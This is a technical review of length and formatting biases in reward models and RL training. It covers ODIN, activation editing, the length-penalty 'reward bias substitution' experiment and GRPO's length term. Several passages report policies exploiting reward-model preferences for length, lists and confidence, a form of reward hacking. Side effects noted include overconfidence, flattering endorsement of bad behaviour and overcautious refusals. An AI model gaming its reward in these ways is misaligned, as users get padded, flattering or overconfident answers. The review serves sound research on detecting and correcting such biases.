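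A reward model can also prefer longer answers with little effect on its accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used regression to estimate what five reward models would choose if both candidates were equally long. In a task on utilitarian judgments, ten extra tokens multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by 2 to 4. Yet the models' estimated accuracy at equal length was within 3 percentage points of their actual accuracy.

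Rewriting answers with a language model comes closer to such a pair, and the RATE study by Reber and colleagues shows how much a second rewrite can change the estimated effect of length. In one of its examples, a reward model scored an untidy forum post about early shooting games at 0.117, a longer rewrite at 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite at 0.147. The longer rewrite scored 0.038 above the original, but it was also cleaner. The two rewrites are both clean and their scores differ by only 0.007, so about four fifths of the apparent effect of length came from other changes.

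In the eight examples that the study prints from this dataset, the average length effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. This is a small sample, but the full results also show much smaller length effects than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be "mainly an artifact" of such comparisons.

Double rewriting was tested on a feature that shouldn't affect a reward model's score, which was whether a film review begins with a vowel. Typos were added to the reviews that did. Estimates from single rewriting wrongly showed that an initial vowel lowered the score, because rewriting also removed the typos. With double rewriting, the estimated effect stayed close to zero however many typos were added.

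Even double rewriting can't separate length from the information that comes with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used the method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) to create pairs for testing reward models and chatbots used as judges. In their sample pair for length, the short answer gives three benefits of exercise. The long one also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so someone who prefers it may want those details rather than the extra length.

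An important advantage of the study is that people judged the same pairs as the models. Formatting appears to be a smaller problem than length, even though the models chose the version with a list or similar structure in 89.5 percent of cases and the longer version in 60.1 percent. For structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 15 percent of pairs, the lowest rate of any feature tested, while their disagreement on length was substantial. Fine-tuning the reward models to dislike added structure raised their disagreement with people from 12.6 to 17.3 percent.

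*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a stricter definition that would avoid this mistake. It counts a feature as a potential bias only if the reward model disagrees with people about it and rewriting responses to change the feature in both directions confirms its influence. A preference for lists shared by people and the reward model would not qualify, though it could still be a fault in the human judgments. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis among human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models.

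### Removing length from the reward model

Another approach is to train the reward model to separate length from quality. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, or heads, that share an internal representation of the answer. The model is trained so that the sum of the two scores predicts people's choices. Training also maximizes the first score's correlation with length and pushes the second's toward zero. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second score.

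The second score had a correlation of −0.03 with length and an accuracy of 69.2 percent on new comparisons, nearly the same as an ordinary reward model's 70.1 percent. But its accuracy on comparisons where people preferred the shorter answer was still only 45.4 percent, up from 39.3, compared with 82.4 percent where they preferred the longer one.

A possible reason is that the method measures correlation across different prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while two answers to another have 300 and 400 words and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. Policies learn from comparisons within a prompt, so training would still favor longer answers.

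Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of earlier methods in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models on school math problems, where an answer can be longer and still correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words), and a verbose correct answer (477 words). If length had no influence, a reward model would score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

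An older model based on DeBERTa did little better than chance with concise answers but often chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length from the training data and seem to have overcorrected. The verbose answers came from a single rewrite, so some of the penalty may be for other changes made in rewriting.

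A correlation between reward and length can also be misleading. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, had a positive correlation of 0.27 on a general benchmark, but Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalize verbosity. It may have scored long answers higher on the benchmark because of their content.

To remove the bias, they first averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes from a text) over verbose answers and subtracted the average over concise ones. This gives a direction *p* associated with verbosity. They then removed the part of each new answer's activations *h* that lies along it:

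$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here *p* has length 1. For the DeBERTa model, the method reduced the correlation between reward and length on the general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. It also removes any other information the model represents along the same direction as verbosity, but average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to new math problems. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Length bias was evidently a minor source of error for these models and problems.

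A reward model with little length bias can still have formatting biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured how often reward models agreed with benchmark labels when the preferred answer had more or less of a feature than the other answer. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, was about 90 percent accurate whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter, but its accuracy was 94.3 percent when that answer had more exclamation marks and 85.6 percent when it had fewer. FsfairX, a larger model, had gaps for both length (95.1 versus 77.9 percent) and exclamation marks (90.8 versus 71.1 percent). The pairs in each group also differ in other ways, so some of these gaps may reflect harder comparisons.

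Shinoda and colleagues tried to correct five such biases, including those for bold text and number of paragraphs, by fixing the activations of fewer than 2 percent of each reward model's neurons at typical values. When the better answer was shorter, this raised the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, only from 77.9 to 78.0 percent. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1 percent, but lowered accuracy from 95.1 to 93.5 percent when the better answer was longer.

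### What the policy learns

Shinoda and colleagues also provide evidence on whether policies pick up a reward model's preference for length, although their main interest was their own correction. They used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to about 60,000 prompts, then trained two policies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement-learning stage. They also tested an earlier correction that uses regression to estimate how much of each score depends on length and subtracts that part.

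| Policy and reward model | Length before training | After training, ordinary scores | After training, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with FsfairX | 1,968 | 2,368 | 1,929 |
| Gemma 2 with FsfairX | 1,507 | 1,931 | 1,522 |
| Llama 3 with GRM | 1,968 | 2,193 | 2,119 |
| Gemma 2 with GRM | 1,507 | 1,779 | 1,659 |

The lengths are in characters. The correction removed essentially all of the growth with FsfairX, which favored longer answers, and between a third and a half of it with GRM. The correction subtracts only the part of the reward estimated from the reward model's own scores to come from length, whereas a plain length penalty would shorten answers regardless of why they were long. It had a larger effect on the more biased model.

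Together with the balanced Stack data, this is good evidence that the length-related part of a reward can make policies write longer answers. It doesn't show that the reward models rewarded length itself, because the regression also subtracts any credit for information that usually comes with length. A learned preference also can't explain every case, since answers grow longer even under rule-based graders that don't score style.

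Some of the evidence for formatting comes from creating the bias experimentally. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding less than 1 percent of biased data gave a reward model a strong format preference. Best-of-*n* and repeated rounds of DPO then readily exploited such preferences.

The claim that extra length lowers quality has the weakest support. In the experiment with Llama 3 and FsfairX, correcting the scores reduced the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 49.7 to 47.1 percent. But its *length-controlled* win rate, an estimate of the result if both answers were equally long, rose from 37.8 to 43.1 percent. The ordinary win rate includes the benefit of any information that the extra length adds, and the length-controlled rate may remove too much of that benefit. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4's concise answers, people preferred them only 10.8 percent of the time. The ordinary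 automated win rate, 16.0 percent, was much closer to that figure than the length-controlled rate, 35.2 percent.

Hu and colleagues also compared models before and after DPO. Training raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 percentage points and lengthened its answers from 184 to 267 words. Against reference answers of similar length, the gain was still 7.0 points, so length accounted for little of the improvement.

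There is better evidence that some of the extra length is useless. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward during PPO, which cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens. The shorter answers won 49 percent of comparisons with the longer ones, so the roughly 100 extra tokens added almost no benefit, even according to judges that may be biased toward length. Reward gained from this extra length counts as reward hacking under the wider definition, although both policies were better than the one they started from.

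Chen and colleagues also compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. Eight students preferred answers from policies trained with the two-headed reward model to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The study used only 60 prompts per comparison, but its result suggests that an ordinary reward model can lead a policy to learn less about content than it could have. A length penalty doesn't fully correct this, and it can also change behavior it wasn't meant to affect, such as how confident the policy's answers sound.

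## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In a controlled experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the model's responses, but the model also got more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. They conclude that the optimization pressure that had favored long responses shifted to favor confident ones, and call this *reward bias substitution*. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty caused these changes, but it doesn't show that confidence took the place of length.

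### What the penalty changed

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family scored its responses to a general set of instructions, and GRPO trained it for 600 steps. The reward for a response with *n* tokens was

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

The researchers used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not certain about this, but I think" lowers the reward by 0.8 points.

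To test general ability, they gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, which it answered with a single letter. They also asked 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. For each of these, the model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, and another language model checked the guess against a reference answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's stated confidence. Two further measures compare confidence with correctness:

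- *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence carries no information about correctness.
- *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
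| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The runs differed only in the penalty and the seed, so the penalty is the likely cause of the differences between columns. Training against the reward model without a penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence. The changes in the last four rows are statistically significant at λ = 8, but at λ = 4 they are smaller and could be due to chance.

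The size of the accuracy loss is much less certain than its existence. The 95 percent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Testing on only 1,000 questions would account for about 0.03 in either direction, so the four runs must have differed a lot. Accuracy figures for each run would show whether all four got worse or one or two collapsed.

Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from lower accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest one. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for the other 0.04. One could just as fairly say that the model got worse at trivia and didn't lower its confidence to match.

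### Whether confidence took the place of length

For substitution to have happened, the reward model must favor confident responses, and the policy must have become more confident because length no longer raised its reward. Some evidence supports the first condition. Fein and colleagues found a bias toward overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Leng and colleagues in which adding a higher stated probability to an otherwise identical response raised its score.

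They acknowledge that they did not test whether the policy came to rely more on confidence. They suggest comparing responses to the same prompt and checking whether the reward model scores the more confident ones higher at equal length. A higher score would confirm that the preference exists among the trained policy's responses, but not that it caused the change, because the penalty might have had the same effect without the preference.

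At λ = 8, responses were 22 tokens shorter than before any training, so the penalty did more than cancel a preference for length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) argues that subtracting a length term creates a separate incentive that depends only on length. A policy can shorten its responses by leaving out hedges and intermediate working. If a policy that has learned to drop its hedges also states higher probabilities, confidence will rise even if the reward model's scores don't depend on it.

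The loss of working probably can't explain the trivia results directly. The question format, taken from *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), asks for the guess and its probability in a single response, so there is little working to lose. A probability of 0.9 also takes no fewer tokens than 0.6, so the penalty doesn't directly favor the higher number. Any effect must have carried over from other kinds of responses. But the same is true of substitution, since general instructions rarely ask for a probability and the reward model would have had few chances to reward a high one.

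The penalized policies may also have sometimes given incomplete guesses or declined to answer. This could lower TriviaQA accuracy without affecting MMLU, where answers are a single letter and can't get any shorter. If the policies were as accurate as before whenever they answered, they would have to decline about 27 percent of the questions to explain the whole fall in accuracy at λ = 8.

Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals, but they consider this explanation unlikely. They point out that rescaling the confidence scores would not change accuracy or AUROC, and that the grader compares guesses with reference answers. Neither point rules out refusals, because a grader would mark a refusal as wrong however the scores were scaled. Reading a few hundred of the answers would show whether the model was refusing.

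The most useful addition would be a run with the penalty but no reward model. The appendix doesn't include one. The experiment covers three cells of a two-by-two design:

| | No length penalty | Length penalty, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | Accuracy 0.56, confidence 0.81 | Not tested |
| Reward model | Accuracy 0.56, confidence 0.80 | Accuracy 0.41, confidence 0.84 |

If the penalty alone produced the same loss of accuracy and rise in confidence, we would not need the reward model's preferences to explain them. If the penalty alone produced neither, the reward model would be a necessary part of the cause, as the substitution explanation requires.

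This comparison would be fair only if the lengths matched, and tuning λ would not make them match. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so when length is the only reward, doubling λ has practically no effect. One could instead reward closeness to 170 tokens, much as Singhal and colleagues did with their length-only reward.

In the forum post *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author used GRPO with a length penalty to train two reasoning models on math. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered too concerning. Penalizing length therefore doesn't always do serious damage, although the models and task were too different to fill the empty cell.

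### What a fixed dataset can't reveal

Lamparth and colleagues also ask more generally how to tell whether a correction removed a bias or moved it. They classify corrections by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They call a feature *spurious* if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

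| Change in true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They put the penalty of 8 in the bottom right cell, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as spurious. They use a separate label for corrections whose outcome depends on the dataset used to estimate the bias.

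Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, for example by checking how often it ranks the better response higher. The paper's first theorem shows that no score of this kind can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the dataset includes the true reward of every response. The proof constructs four cases that have the same dataset, reward model and correction, and differ only in the starting policy, which the dataset doesn't describe.

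A version of the construction uses three features: length, confidence and quality. Under each starting policy, all three are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The true reward is quality alone, the proxy is the sum of all three features, and the correction removes length from the sum. With a KL penalty of β = 1, optimizing a reward shifts each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the reward. Average confidence is therefore 1 plus its correlation with length when the policy is optimized against the original proxy, and 1 when it is optimized against the corrected proxy. The same holds for quality.

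| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The table reverses the sign of one correlation in the original proof so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment. The classification doesn't depend on this sign, because any change in another spurious feature counts as contamination. For example, a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would count as contaminated.

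The example also shows that substitution in this formal sense doesn't require any extra reward for confidence. The corrected proxy gives confidence the same weight as the original did. Confidence rises because longer responses tend to be less confident, so rewarding length had kept it down. The loss of hedges in shorter responses would fit this description well, so the experiment could be a case of substitution as the paper defines it, even if no pressure moved from length to confidence.

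According to the second theorem, measurements on the two trained policies' own responses are enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the average features and true reward of those responses define the outcomes. The guarantee covers only measured features and requires a good measure of true reward. With MMLU as that measure, the penalty of 8 would have looked harmless.

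The first theorem has one exception. If the dataset consists of the starting policy's own responses and β is known, researchers can estimate what each trained policy would produce by reweighting those responses, as Aouad and colleagues did.

### Corrections that pass their own tests

To see whether this gap matters in practice, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The method by Fein and colleagues removes a direction associated with verbosity from the reward model's activations. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 responses to general instructions, with and without each correction.

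Subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But best-of-*n* only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model. The win rates compare responses chosen with the corrected scores to those chosen with the original scores, after adjusting for length.

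| Reward model | Original correlation | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
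| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve made the within-prompt correlation stronger for three of the models and weaker for two. All four newer models ended up favoring shorter responses, probably because prompts that call for long responses also tend to get higher scores. Suppose the score rises by 2 points per 100 words across all prompts, but by only 0.5 among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting 2 points per 100 words removes the overall pattern but leaves a penalty of 1.5 points per 100 words within each prompt.

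On math problems, all five reward models favored longer answers after the same correction, and the within-prompt correlation between length and score grew stronger for the four newer models. Harder problems probably get longer solutions and lower scores, which would reverse the correlation when all problems are pooled. The average share of correct picks fell from 62.1 to 61.2 percent, mostly because one model's share fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

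These results show that a correction can pass its own test and still make selection worse. They aren't evidence of substitution, because the re-test didn't measure confidence or any other untargeted feature. The re-test also used a single default strength for the curve, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. The method that removes a direction did better overall, but it had the largest drop in the table, for the Allen Institute model, which had slightly favored shorter responses before the correction.

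Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in reward models or preference training. None reported enough information to certify success under their classification. In five, true reward seemed to fall in at least one setting, though the only evidence for two of these was the re-test above. One of the other three was the paper by Singhal and colleagues. In its length-balancing experiment, the new policy won only 44 percent of comparisons with the ordinary one on the RLCD dialogues.

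Twelve more papers reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. No paper in the review measured confidence in the trained policy's responses. These are serious gaps in the evidence, but many of the corrections may still work. The standard is also demanding, since it requires that no other spurious feature change by more than the measurement error.

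### When removing a cause seems to change nothing

Substitution can make a real cause look harmless, as with the blocked junk answer in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. Suppose a policy can write plain, padded or overconfident answers, which the reward model scores 2, 3 and 2.5. The policy learns to pad, even though padded and overconfident answers are both 2 points worse in true quality than plain ones.

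If engineers remove only the reward for padding, the policy becomes overconfident and quality doesn't improve. If they remove only the reward for confidence, nothing changes, because the policy was padding anyway. Removing both rewards would raise quality by 2 points, but each separate test makes the bias it targets look harmless. Engineers would learn more from reading the policy's responses than from the unchanged quality, because the responses in the first test would show overconfidence replacing padding.

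The experiment with the length penalty doesn't follow this pattern. Without the penalty, accuracy stayed at its starting level, so overconfidence didn't replace any measured harm. Lamparth and colleagues cite a closer example from Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a similar penalty while training three other language models. The models' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized model, so the refusals may also have occurred without the penalty. The pattern has better support in image classification, where Li and colleagues (2023) found that correcting for one known shortcut made classifiers rely more on another.

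It helps to know in advance which features tend to change together. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery.

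In the training experiment, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. But giving in to a challenge is different from endorsing bad behavior, and the model already gave in on 65 percent of its correct answers before training. A better test would measure how the policies trained with the penalty respond to posts like these, and whether they endorse the bad behavior.

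## Longer wrong answers under a rule-based grader

Responses can also grow longer during training when the grader checks only the final answer. Such a grader has no learned preference for length, so that can't be the cause. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO. Its responses grew throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to check and correct its own reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO itself causes some of the growth, particularly in wrong answers. If they are right, that part of the growth is due to optimizer dynamics, and changing the algorithm should remove it without any change to the reward.

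### Why a long wrong answer costs less per token

For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each response $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. It then maximizes the average, over the group and over all questions, of an objective $L_i$ for each response:

$$L_i=\frac{C_{i,1}+C_{i,2}+\dots+C_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}, \qquad C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \tilde\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i\big), \qquad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

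Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The clipped ratio $\tilde\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

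The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ starts at 1, so the first update raises or lowers the log-probability of every token in a response with a weight proportional to $\hat A_i/|y_i|$. If half the answers in a group are right, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
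| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Training therefore suppresses the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as the short one. Short wrong answers should disappear faster, leaving longer ones. Among right answers, training favors shorter responses because it reinforces them more strongly.

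These pulls can cancel. If the group contains two answers of each kind in the table, the weights on the short answers add up to zero, and so do the weights on the long ones. Training would then have no net effect on length for a policy that couldn't tell in advance whether its answer would be right. If wrong answers are mostly the longer ones, perhaps because they ramble or repeat themselves, GRPO still pushes them down, but more weakly than it would without the division. The length term is therefore better understood as weakening the penalty on long wrong answers than as rewarding them.

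Dividing by the standard deviation treats long and short answers to the same question alike, but it shifts training toward very hard and very easy questions, which may call for answers of different lengths. This division may have helped junk answers spread on hard problems in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the feature that distinguishes GRPO from similar algorithms that also compare responses to one question.

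The length term is much more widespread. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the PPO code in all five popular open-source projects they checked divides by response length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every text fills a context of the same fixed length and the division makes no difference. Someone who switched from GRPO to one of these versions of PPO and still saw long wrong answers might wrongly conclude that the algorithm was not the cause.

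### Removing two terms at once

To test their explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO uses a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, in place of each response's length. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on five math benchmarks.

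Responses got longer as the reward rose under both algorithms. They kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward began to level off, but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the benchmarks were also substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. A second comparison, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on math, gave a similar result.

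The similar accuracy makes this a fairly good test, because both policies presumably failed on many of the same questions. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain why GRPO's wrong answers were longer. However, Liu, Chen and colleagues present the lengths only as training curves and report no variation between random seeds. They also never removed one division without the other, so the experiment shows that one or both lengthened wrong answers, but not which. Their argument about tokens concerns only the first division.

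### Harder questions and useful reasoning

Hard questions tend to need longer answers and produce more mistakes. Wrong answers can therefore get longer on average even if the policy's answers to each question stay the same length. Suppose wrong answers are 200 tokens long on easy questions and 800 on hard ones. If a policy makes 50 mistakes of each kind, its wrong answers average 500 tokens. If training eliminates 40 of the easy mistakes and none of the hard ones, the average rises to 700.

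This could account for a small change that *R²PO* (2026) reports on the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, right answers still averaged 212 tokens, but the average length of wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens.

Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they compare R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions. They suggest that harder questions explain why its wrong answers are longer than its right ones. Their figures, in characters, also raise a larger difficulty for the GRPO explanation:

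| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Right and wrong answers both grew eightfold in length, although dividing by length should make right answers shorter. The length term therefore can't explain the growth of right answers. The comparison leaves out responses that hit the length limit, which may have been mostly wrong, so it probably understates the growth of wrong answers.

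A simpler explanation for that increase is that longer reasoning earns more reward because it helps the model get the right answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares the accuracy of policies trained with length penalties of different strengths. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 27.4 to 35.6 percent as its responses got longer.

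Longer responses help only up to a point. On the 2024 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter base model scored 24.7 percent with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5 percent without a length penalty, when its responses averaged over 12,000 tokens. In many of the settings with very long responses, the policy's most frequent answer was correct on more questions, but its individual answers varied more.

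The unpenalized run also shows that responses can grow past the most useful length without GRPO's length term. Nohara and colleagues trained it with a version of the DAPO algorithm's objective, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. For a given advantage, every token in a group then has the same weight regardless of response length. They still divided by the standard deviation, which could have contributed to the growth.

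### Testing the terms separately

Nohara and colleagues also compared this objective with GRPO's. Both use the same advantages, so the comparison isolates the length term. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained with GRPO gave wrong answers much longer than its right ones. So did the same model trained with a third method, which divides by each response's length in a different way. Training with these two methods was also unstable on this model, but not on one that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs.

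They attribute the difference to how much the lengths vary among answers to the same question. Early in training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the other. This fits the mechanism well, because if all the answers to a question had the same length, dividing by that length would affect them all equally. The test is the best support for the claim that the length term matters, and also suggests that the effect is much weaker for some models.

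Another approach is to stop training on wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model either only to raise the probability of its right answers or also to lower the probability of its wrong ones. When they trained on right answers only, the model's wrong answers stayed about as long as its right ones. When they trained on both, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, as they did under GRPO.

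Samineni and colleagues attribute the longer wrong answers to the division by length, but they did not test a version without it. Wrong answers could grow longer even if every token had the same weight, because lowering the probability of short wrong answers moves probability to other responses, some of which may be long and wrong. Right answers also became slightly longer in the runs that included wrong ones, although the length term should have shortened them. Dropping the wrong answers would not have been a good fix, because accuracy was 53.6 percent without them and 65.9 percent with them.

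In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) indirectly tested whether the divisions cause the longer wrong answers. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on only right answers or only wrong answers, then measured how much accuracy it lost when they cut the response limit from 32,768 to 8,192 tokens. A policy that relies on long responses should lose more accuracy.

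| Accuracy lost on AIME 2024 | Standard GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong answers only | 5.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Trained on right answers only | 3.8 points | 3.7 points |

Training on wrong answers made the policy more dependent on long responses. Most of that difference remained under Dr. GRPO, so removing the divisions seems to have changed little. This is weak evidence about length, since accuracy under a length limit also depends on what the long responses contain. This type of model also gives answers to the same question that vary relatively little in length, so the length term had less variation to act on.

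Neither term seems to affect accuracy much when the grader is reliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dividing by the standard deviation has little effect when rewards are sparse and noise-free, but does harm when a reward model gives noisy scores that lie close together. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, removing first the length term and then both terms. With both removed (Dr. GRPO), accuracy after 80 steps was 52.9 and 54.4 percent on two seeds, compared with 52.6 percent for a standard run, which is roughly the difference one would expect between seeds. This design could have settled which term lengthens wrong answers, but Hou compared only accuracy.

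### The same division in a different algorithm

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that the effect is small. They argue that right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each GRPO update, so the length term's influence is "not very significant". This agrees with the cancellation described above, but they did not test it by running GRPO with and without the term.

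They studied GSPO, an algorithm that computes one probability ratio for a whole response and clips entire responses instead of single tokens. It also weights each token by the inverse of the response's length. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, responses grew under GRPO but shrank under GSPO. They argue that GSPO's clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the pull toward short right answers dominates.

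Liu, Yin and colleagues then multiplied each response's contribution by its length to cancel the division. This raised the average response length of a 7-billion-parameter text model from 2,611 tokens with GSPO to 3,940, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8 to 14.7 percent. In the Dr. GRPO experiment, responses were shorter without the length term. Both results are compatible with the mechanism, because its overall effect depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the updates. Average length is therefore a poor test of the mechanism. The researchers would need to report the lengths of right and wrong answers separately to show that each had changed in the predicted direction.

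Changing the training questions could also reverse the trend. With GSPO and the same vision-language model, responses got shorter on one dataset of science and general reasoning questions, but got longer when the researchers added a set of harder math problems. Both runs used the same algorithm, so the increase must have come from the questions and the kind of answers that earned reward on them.

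### How much the algorithm explains

The length term probably explains little of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, since right answers grew as much as wrong ones. It is more likely to explain the late growth of wrong answers in small base models, especially where answers to the same question differ greatly in length. Nobody has held the questions fixed and measured how much of that growth it explains.

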